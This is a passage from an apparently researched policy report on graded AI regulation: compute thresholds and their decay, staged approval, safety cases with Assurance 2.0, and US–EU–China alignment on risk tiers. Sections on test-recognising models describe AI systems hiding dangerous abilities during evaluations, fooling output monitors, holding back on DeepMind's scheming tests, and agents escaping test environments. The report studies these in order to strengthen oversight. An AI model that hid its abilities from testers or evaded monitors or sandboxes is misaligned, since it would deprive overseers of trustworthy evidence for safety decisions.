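The 737 MAX strained that trust. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. According to Bellamy (2019), the panel that then examined the FAA's work included representatives of the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading regulator.

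The panel criticized how the FAA had supervised Boeing, and a common limit of one in a billion could not settle that. Each regulator also had to trust the other to examine a manufacturer's assumptions before accepting its rating. The damage did not make the written rules diverge, however. Broderick reported in *FAA Finalizes System Safety Assessment Changes* that the 2024 rule brought American requirements into line with similar European standards.

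## Why AI is harder to grade than devices, pathogens or aircraft

AI companies and lawmakers have borrowed from all three older systems, but those systems depend on conditions that frontier AI often lacks.

| System | What rises with the tier | Who assigns the tier | When | Who must supply the proof | How a wrong tier comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Strength of evidence and depth of review | Regulators or written rules, by type of device | Before sale | The manufacturer | Recalls and patient registries, often years later |
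| Biosafety | Containment, plus a few checks that it works | National lists for organisms; the laboratory's own assessment for each kind of work | Before the work starts | Mostly the laboratory | Infections, incident reports, surprising results |
| Aircraft systems | How rare a failure must be, and depth of analysis | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator's review | During design | The manufacturer | Trouble in service, including crashes |
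| AI company frameworks and the EU Code | Mainly safeguards, occasionally proof | The company | Usually after tests on a trained model | The company, which also judges most of it | Later tests, incidents, outside evaluators |
| AI licensing and approval proposals | Safeguards, earlier approval, sometimes proof | Legislation or an agency, often by compute | Before training, in the stricter versions | The developer in the stricter versions, the government in the milder ones | Untried |

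All of these systems set stricter requirements where the potential harm is greater, and all rely on information from the party that wants to proceed. In all of them, as the 737 MAX showed for aircraft, a hazard rated too low escapes the scrutiny that might have revealed the mistake. Device and aircraft regulators have mostly corrected such mistakes afterwards. The Australian registry identified the failing metal hip implants, and investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes to MCAS. These failures harmed patients and passengers, but each reached a limited number of people before the rules changed.

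If an escaped pathogen caused a pandemic, it might be too late to correct the grading, and the same might be true of the worst AI failures. A regulator of frontier AI therefore needs to get the top tier right in advance. It may have to choose that tier before there is a model to examine, and then rely on tests that become less trustworthy as models improve.

### Choosing a tier before the model exists

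A pacemaker has at least a detailed design before anyone classifies it, and doctors have already seen most dangerous pathogens in patients. Developers begin training an AI model with chips, data and a plan, and nobody can test the model's abilities until training has produced some. Among regulators in older fields, only those who review enhanced pathogens face a similar problem.

Some precautions must be in place before the result is known. The model's weights need protection from theft during the training run, and staff may use a new model inside the company long before its release.

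Regulators have turned to compute because they can know it in advance. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), it became the usual stand-in for capability because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. Officials can also count compute, detect large concentrations of it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and suggests that developers could be required to assess a run's risks before starting it if it would cross such a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for a global compute limit because it would apply even to dangers nobody has foreseen, which tests for dangerous abilities miss.

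### How a compute threshold goes stale

The trouble is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, on a single scale. They then fitted a simple relation between a model's capability score C and its training compute F:

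C = k × ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute a developer needs to reach the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The central estimates were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give exp(1.77), or a factor of about six each year.

That figure depends heavily on k, which the researchers could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone gives a fall of about fourfold a year, and another gives about 20-fold. The full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year.

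Other estimates vary just as widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses a factor of about three. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the benchmark study, gives a best guess of ten and an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, bases its figure of 60 on how little compute successive models needed to reach each of several capability levels.

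The differences matter a great deal for a rule that sets its line at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a 10²⁵ FLOP run matches today's 10²⁶ FLOP run | FLOP needed to match it after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 15 months | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 12 months | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 × 10²⁰ |

At the fastest rate, a single chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish the matching training run in under two months. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses this situation, where one consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, as an example of when governing AI through compute would become infeasible.

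There are good reasons to doubt the fastest rate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post objects that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models looked efficient by comparison. MIRI's own method gives a rate of 16 instead of 60 if it takes the median of the trends. A regulator should still care about this kind of catching up, because a threshold fails whenever someone can match a dangerous model with far less compute, even if the first developer was wasteful.

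Ho also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, and that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. In one experiment he describes, replacing an older design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of about six at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, figures from the biggest models overstate how soon small developers will be able to build models with dangerous abilities.

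Training compute can also misrank models at release. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, where a model learns from a vast amount of text, as for the post-training that follows. From around September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pre-training compute tenfold and keep the same performance. A rule with a compute threshold between the two models would probably have put the stronger one in the lower tier.

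Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. But the case raised a longer-lasting question about which compute to count. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, a regulator could reasonably include the large model's compute or leave it out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to get around a compute threshold. Adapting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute, and letting a model reason for longer when people use it can make it more capable without further training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a single measure that combines training compute with the compute used to run the model. That would be more accurate, but the compute used to run a model depends largely on its users after release, so an official couldn't know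 it before training.

Some officials can lower a compute threshold as training methods improve. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full new law, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise theirs. Each reduction covers more developers, most of whose models will be harmless, so a lower threshold is better for deciding which models to examine than for judging which are dangerous. Restricting compute might slow the rate at which a threshold becomes outdated a little, since researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms.

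### Forecasts, checkpoints and tiers of risk

A developer can estimate a model's capability better by training small versions of it first than by counting compute alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model completes half the time.

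If three small training runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, produce models that can complete tasks of 5, 15 and 45 minutes, the trend implies 135 minutes for the next run. But if the multiplier could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, the forecast ranges from 112 to 158 minutes. A developer could not then rule out reaching a higher tier that starts at 120 minutes.

Such forecasts are reliable only if the big run uses the same recipe. Ho and colleagues checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024, and the result was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. In simulations, the method usually took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. With that many false alarms, a regulator could use an alarm to order extra tests, but not to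 move a company into a higher tier.

Approving a model in stages lets the regulator correct a poor forecast. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 Oxford workshop's outline of how this might work. Before training, the developer would forecast the model's abilities from its compute, data and design, and put it in a preliminary tier. Some protections, such as security for the weights, would begin at once. Staff would test the model at checkpoints during pre-training, at the end of pre-training, and after post-training. They would also reassess released models when new tools made them more capable or new attackers appeared.

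Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much a test partway through training would miss. Doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, to a model's score, while the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05. If a half-finished model behaves roughly like a smaller finished one, a test halfway through pre-training should miss only about a ninth of that gap. But post-training comes later, and if reasoning methods are worth ten times the pre-training compute, as Epoch AI estimated, they add another 0.39, more than a third of the gap. The tests after post-training therefore matter most, and by then the company has spent nearly all of its money and has the strongest reasons to want a pass.

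The Oxford group also wanted tiers to depend on expected harm, not just on ability. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% would not. A model could then move up a tier without changing, for instance because someone published a way around its safeguards. Governments would have to supply some of the information, since they know more than AI companies about what hostile groups can do.

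Cybersecurity is a promising place to start estimating expected harm because companies already record attacks and small AI-enabled harms will probably appear before large ones. Loss of control is much harder to estimate. The group recommended detailed scenarios where numbers would be too uncertain, and tiers of ability where even scenarios would not work. The gravest risks could therefore end up being judged by tiers again, even though that method is cruder.

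Caputo and colleagues also made one of the clearest proposals for standards of proof that rise by tier. Each tier would have a safety buffer to allow for measurement error, and a developer who wanted to shrink it would need stronger evidence. Unlike the margins in the EU's Code, the buffers would have to be larger in higher tiers, although the group did not say by how much.

### Tests that a model can recognise

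Unlike an aircraft sensor, a capable AI model might behave better because an inspector is present. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". The report also concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. The paper cites other research that found models could give dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that relied on reading their output.

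A small calculation shows how much this costs. Reviewers begin by thinking a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A safe model always passes their tests, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the tests and hides what it can do, which happens with probability h. After a pass, their confidence that the model is safe is

1 / (1 + h).

Suppose evaluators start out 50% confident that a model is safe, and let h be the chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave well on them. If h is 10%, a perfect set of results leaves the evaluators 91% confident. To be 99% confident, they need h to be about 1% or less. Running more tests of the same kind barely helps, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. Under the 3/n rule for aircraft software, more tests without a failure keep raising confidence, because the rule assumes that the program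 behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

One way to lower h is to read the model's written reasoning, where a plan to deceive might show up. Reading it this way is getting harder too, as OpenAI acknowledged when it proposed its perplexity thresholds.

Outsiders also see less of the evidence when the stakes are higher, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call an "evidential inversion". Anyone can usually rerun an ordinary test of image recognition, because researchers publish the test and the code. When a company reports that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, it often publishes a short summary and keeps the test private, with good reason, since a detailed test could itself help a weapon maker. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but outsiders still could not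 reproduce the main safety results.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to limit what researchers can claim if they cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers. These researchers could still describe their results, but could not use them to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. A regulator could adopt the same rule, which would put some pressure on companies to let inspectors in.

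### An outside review of a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind claimed in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked those abilities.

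*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They first asked how demanding they should be, using three factors from car safety: how bad the harm could be, how widely people would be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. They concluded that the case needed to be very rigorous, because the model might be used throughout Google, a company of about 185,000 people that runs services used around the world, and it was unclear how well staff could control it.

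They found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The evidence did not rule out that the model had held back. They concluded that behavioural tests alone could not give enough assurance for such a serious decision, and said that experience in other safety-critical industries supported this.

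The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, without anyone hiding anything. Their other example, a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion they had chosen as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, and a model that set out to cause harm might face more resistance. Still, the CrowdStrike case is enough to show that the argument's first step needed more support than DeepMind gave it.

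The reviewers could not tell whether this safety case was part of DeepMind's release decision or a piece of research, and they judged it by the standards of a release decision. They praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument, which made their criticism possible.

One concern would apply to any safety case that relies on what a model cannot do. Developers want models to understand their own situation because this makes the models more useful. They are therefore trying to create an ability that their safety cases require the models to lack, whereas aircraft manufacturers do not try to make their sensors less reliable.

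### Adding up confidence

The DeepMind reviewers and Barrett and colleagues (2025) both used a method called Assurance 2.0. Reviewers first check that each step of the argument follows from the ones below it. They weigh the evidence by asking whether they would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. They also search for defeaters, specific doubts that could undermine a claim, such as whether a test was so hard that even a dangerous model would fail it. Until someone answers a defeater or formally accepts the remaining risk, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it.

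Only then do reviewers consider putting a number on their confidence. A simple safety case might need five claims to be true:

- The tests cover the dangerous abilities that matter.
- The testers got the best performance the model can give.
- The model did not hide anything.
- The safeguards will stop most misuse.
- The company will notice the rest in time to act.

If reviewers are 95% confident in each of five independent claims, their confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That leaves nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one is false.

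Adding up the doubts is more cautious than multiplying the confidence in each claim. If five claims each carry 5% doubt, the total is 25%, so confidence in all five is at least 75%, however the claims are related. Both methods can give very low confidence when the evidence is weaker. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, reviewers believed three claims at 60%, 90% and 80%, and had some doubt about the reasoning that connected them. Multiplying gave about 20% confidence overall, and adding the doubts gave a minimum of 0%.

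These figures can be too pessimistic. Several claims may depend on the same team and budget, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If all five always did so, confidence would be 95% instead of 77%. A more thorough author also gets a lower total, because each extra claim written down reduces it. The method lets reviewers adjust for this by hand, but two reviewers might adjust differently.

Several arguments for the same claim should raise confidence more if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But a developer might argue both that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that it would not misuse one, and support both arguments with tests that the model could recognise. If the model deceived the testers, both arguments would fail, much as different versions of an aircraft program fail on the same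 difficult inputs.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the individual estimates less subjective by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their views. Other people can repeat the procedure, which is an improvement, but the models might share the same blind spots each time. Assurance 2.0 recommends using probabilities mainly for less critical systems, whereas a rising standard of proof would need them most for critical ones.

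Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have made the problem harder by looking for nearly all their evidence at the end of development. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to start the safety case before training and to record which data they removed, which training methods they rejected as too risky, and what they did about each hazard. This evidence is useful for frontier AI because a model cannot fake a decision that people made before it existed. But the evidence is indirect, and as with software assurance levels, nobody has shown how much a careful process reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

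### When no developer can meet the standard

A rising standard requires more confidence as models become more capable, but the best available evidence may support less. At some level of capability, the required confidence could exceed what the evidence can support. The next table combines the B / (B + H) rule, using a benefit of 1, with the calculation about models that recognise tests. The values of h are invented, and reviewers begin with even odds in each row.

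| Harm if the model is unsafe | Confidence the rule requires | Chance that a dangerous model would hide (h) | Confidence after perfect test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 1% | 99% |
| 99 | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 20% | 83% |

The first model passes, and the other two fail even with perfect results. It would be reasonable to start with more doubt about the stronger models, and doing so widens the gap. For real models, Barrett and colleagues left open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

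Critics can fairly object that a top tier no one could pass would be an unannounced ban. Where the ban began would depend on the quality of testing that year as well as on how dangerous the model was. Such a tier would also tempt officials not to enforce it. The FDA kept metal hips in its highest class for decades while letting companies sell them through an easier route, and a government under pressure from its AI industry might do the same with its top tier.

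Feakins and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the possible harm is human extinction, a developer could treat its severity as infinite, which would make even a negligible probability too high. British safety law avoids this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Applied to AI, this standard would avoid a ban, but it would judge whether further reductions are reasonable rather than whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could do everything reasonable and still leave a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster.

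Some supporters of a rising standard reply that it is meant to stop such models. Caputo and colleagues accept that as long as attackers can remove or get around safeguards, some extremely capable systems may be unacceptable whatever their developers do, and that no one should deploy them. A standard that no developer can yet meet also differs from an ordinary ban, because better evidence would allow deployment without a new law. The standard gives companies a reason to pay for safety research if they believe they could eventually pass. If they see no chance of passing, they will spend the money on lobbying against it.

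Others hope that new kinds of evidence will close the gap. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the most discussed, and Feakins and colleagues mention it as a possible source of qualitative evidence for a safety case. It could help with models that recognise tests because it does not depend on their behaviour. If a method caught nine out of ten models that were hiding something, it would cut h from 10% to 1% and raise the reviewers' confidence from 91% to 99%. Researchers can measure how many a method catches by testing it on models they have deliberately trained to deceive, but they would have to assume that a model that learned to deceive by itself would look similar inside.

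A developer can also seek approval for a more limited use. The DeepMind reviewers' three factors are severity, exposure and control, so a company that could not justify a public release might still justify letting 20 researchers use the model on isolated computers. In the table, a restriction that reduced the possible harm from 999 to 9 would lower the required confidence from 99.9% to 90%. The company would then have to prove that the isolation works, which engineers can test directly, unlike the model's intentions. The proof would need to be strong, because OpenAI's agents have escaped from test environments more than once.

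## Would states agree on where the tiers fall and how steeply proof rises?

The weights of a trained model are files that a thief can carry across a border in minutes, and a model running in one country can break into computers in another. If one country demands 99.9% confidence from its developers and another accepts 90%, people in the first are still exposed to the second's mistakes. The protection a rising standard gives therefore depends partly on whether other states adopt a similar one.

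### Where the lines fall now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission and bears the burden of proof if it argues that its model doesn't belong in this upper tier. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute there.

American states have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn at least $500 million a year. New York adopted the same test, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by CSIS, a Washington research institute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists Illinois among the states that California inspired. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which lawmakers in California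 and New York considered and then dropped.

The American threshold is ten times the European one, so it covers far fewer models. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that by May 2026 about fifteen models had been trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and only three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) with more. The EU's threshold covers all of these models, while California's covers only the last three, which come from two companies. The true numbers are probably higher, since companies rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic has no model among the three, but it already prepares a safety document to comply with California's law.

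Outsiders don't know where the federal government sets its threshold for testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that nobody has to publish the results or disclose who took part. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

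The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of Trump, describes this as licensing in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That is a fair description of what happened to those models, but a licence normally comes with published conditions. Here, rival developers and other governments cannot find out what evidence satisfied officials.

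China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, is guidance, not law. It grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely severe. The grade depends on how capable a system is and on where and how widely people use it, not on a compute threshold.

Two Chinese organisations have proposed something closer to the Western company policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risks. If a model is below the yellow line, in the green zone, its developer can release it routinely while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, the developer must add safeguards and control who uses the model. In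 the red zone, it must suspend development, deployment or both.

When the laboratory tested recent models, none crossed a red line. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

### Which schemes fit together

A developer can obey all these rules at once. Any model above California's line is also above the EU's, and CSIS found the same four duties in every scheme it compared: write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks and reduce them. CSIS attributes the similarity partly to overlap among the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice.

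The schemes often place the same model in different tiers, however. The table applies them to four invented models.

| Model | EU | California and New York | Shanghai zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, developer earns $2 billion, no warning signs in tests | Upper tier unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Outside the main duties | Green |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developer earns $100 million, no warning signs | Upper tier unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Outside the main duties | Green |
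| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, developer earns $100 million, early warning for cyberattacks | Lower tier unless the Commission designates it | Outside the main duties | Yellow |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developer earns $2 billion, early warning for cyberattacks | Upper tier | Main duties apply | Yellow |

The Shanghai zones fit best with the policies of the American companies. A yellow line serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and the biological result follows the same logic as Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out a danger. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could probably agree that a given test result warranted a warning.

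China's national framework is harder to match with the others because it grades a model by its use, so one model can have several grades. A model could have a high grade when it helps run a power grid and a low one when it writes dialogue for a game. Grading by use suits the regulation of products, as in the international scheme for medical software, but it cannot determine how much proof a developer must provide before training begins.

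Jurisdictions also differ on which harms count. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's list of serious incidents includes the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment. California could therefore accept a model that the EU rejects, even if their officials agreed on everything it might do.

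None of these rules puts a number on how sure anyone must be that a model is safe. The EU's safety margins come closest, but each company decides how large they are. States have begun to agree on which documents to ask for, but agreeing on what the documents must prove is much harder.

### Signs of agreement

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Twenty companies have now signed. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and CSIS reports that only Anthropic scored B minus or higher for keeping the promises in a tracker by Project Midas.

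At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign their statement. A prominent Chinese company did sign the industry commitments, so for a time it had accepted more in this area than its government had.

The most specific support for graded proof came from scientists. In September 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, among them Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Venice under the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed early-warning thresholds. Models below them would need only limited testing, but a developer would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before deploying a model above them. The scientists described the safety case as a quantitative analysis that would persuade the scientific community, and they wanted it independently audited.

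Scientists from both countries endorsed this standard of proof, which rises by tier, but it does not bind their governments. The statement gives no figure for "high confidence", and two years later nobody has shown how to produce such an analysis for a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

Governments have moved more slowly. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In Washington in September, they announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments' descriptions of these plans are almost the same, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it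 respected the American wording but kept using its own (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the closest the talks have come to the question of proof. By comparing their tests, governments could at least learn whether they would reach the same result about the same model.

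Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. At the summit, Trump spoke against global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said soon afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, The Epoch Times, 2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

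The planned AI incident channel between the US and China will be an early test of whether the two governments can agree on any threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. An AI agent breaking into a foreign website might qualify, but reporting it would also reveal what that country's agents can do. If the governments cannot agree on which incidents to report, they are unlikely to agree on when a training run needs a safety case.

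### Whose models a line catches

Any argument about where a tier begins is partly about whose models will be in it. American companies developed all three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's count. If a global tier began there, American developers would have to start producing more proof at once, while China could accept it with little immediate effect on its own developers.

The advantage would also grow. Suppose the largest American runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest Chinese runs use 5 × 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a Chinese run of the same size next year would match a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today but still fall below the line. American negotiators would want the line to drop every year, or to depend on capability instead of compute.

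Some American lawmakers seem to have already tried to set thresholds that cover a Chinese competitor. An early version of New York's bill covered cheap "distilled" models, which learn from the output of larger ones, and CSIS thinks this was probably a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Michigan bill appears to have a similar aim, since it covers models that cost as little as $5 million if the developer has spent $100 million on models within a year. New York dropped its provision, probably because other techniques could produce small, dangerous models that the definition would miss.

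Revenue tests also favour some states. A laboratory funded mainly by government may build a very capable model while earning almost no revenue, and the $500 million test would exclude it.

China has its own reasons to distrust compute as a basis for the tiers. The United States limits which chips China can buy, and in November it moved to restrict Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres. A treaty limit on compute signed now would start to constrain China just as its chipmakers caught up and the shortage ended. Chinese officials who share Bessent's view that those chipmakers are many years behind might still sign, but those who expect to catch up sooner would not.

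A line based on ability would treat the two countries more evenly, because it would apply to whoever built the dangerous model. It would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a government would have to give foreigners access to its best model before they could test the model's skill at cyberattacks. The government would also have a reason not to look too closely, since a national champion found to have crossed the line would face extra duties.

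Bessent has argued that Chinese models are responsible for AI-based attacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that believes this will see any tier that slows its own developers but not the other side's as a loss of security. China could reason the same way about American models.

These motives matter less for some dangers. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons abilities to non-state groups. Neither government gains if a terrorist group can build a pathogen, whichever country's model helped. American company policies and the Shanghai framework already have thresholds for biological weapons, so these weapons are the most promising place for a first common tier.

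### How much doubt to accept

Two states could put a model in the same tier, agree from the same evidence that there is a 5% chance it is dangerous, and still disagree about whether to allow it. Under the rule from the first section, a state should approve a model only if the probability of harm is below B / (B + H), where B is the benefit if the model is safe and H is the harm if it is not.

Suppose two states agree that a model's risk of causing harm is between 1% and 10%. State A thinks the possible harm is nine times the benefit, so it accepts a risk of up to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and approves the model. State B thinks the harm is 99 times the benefit, so it accepts a risk of up to 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and refuses. More tests would end the disagreement only if they moved the estimate above 10% or below 1%.

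The two states could reach such different figures even if they shared the same values and scientific judgement. A model's profits go mostly to the country that built it, while a pandemic or a loss of control would affect everyone. Suppose a model's worldwide benefit is 1 and its worldwide harm would be 99. Its home country has a little under 5% of the world's people and would suffer the same share of the harm, but it receives half the benefit.

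| Whose interests count | Benefit | Harm | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 0.5 | 94.5 | About 0.5% |
| The whole world | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A government that considered only its own citizens would accept ten times as much risk as the world should, and about nineteen times as much as the other countries would want. Countries without frontier developers therefore have good reason to ask for stricter proof, while wealthy countries with large AI companies have a financial reason to resist it. Sharing the benefits would narrow the gap, and if each country's share of the benefit matched its share of the harm, they would all accept a risk of up to 1%.

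Competition widens the disagreement between states. The first section showed that if refusal itself causes a loss C, the limit becomes (B + C) / (B + H). If a state accepts the worldwide figures of 1 for B and 99 for H, but believes that holding back would let its rival win a contest worth 9, its limit rises from 1% to 10%. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", which implies a very large C.

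If the rival has to meet the same standard, refusing a model no longer gives the rival the lead, so C falls towards zero and the state's limit falls back to 1%. Two governments that seem to want very different standards before an agreement may want much the same one once both have signed and can check on each other. Without verification, the state still fears losing the race and its limit stays at 10%.

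States can also agree on the lowest tier but disagree about higher ones. For example, if two states both think harm would be nine times the benefit at the lowest tier, both would accept a 10% chance of harm there. But if state A thinks the ratio grows about tenfold with each tier and state B thinks it grows about a hundredfold, then two tiers up A accepts about 0.1% and B about 0.001%. An early agreement covering only modest models would look like a success without revealing this disagreement.

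Few governments would want to publish these figures. An official who announced a limit of 1% would be telling voters that a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe was acceptable. Governments would therefore be tempted to write a treaty that requires stronger proof in graver cases without saying how much stronger. International courts already have experience with such a rule.

### A gradient that nobody wrote down

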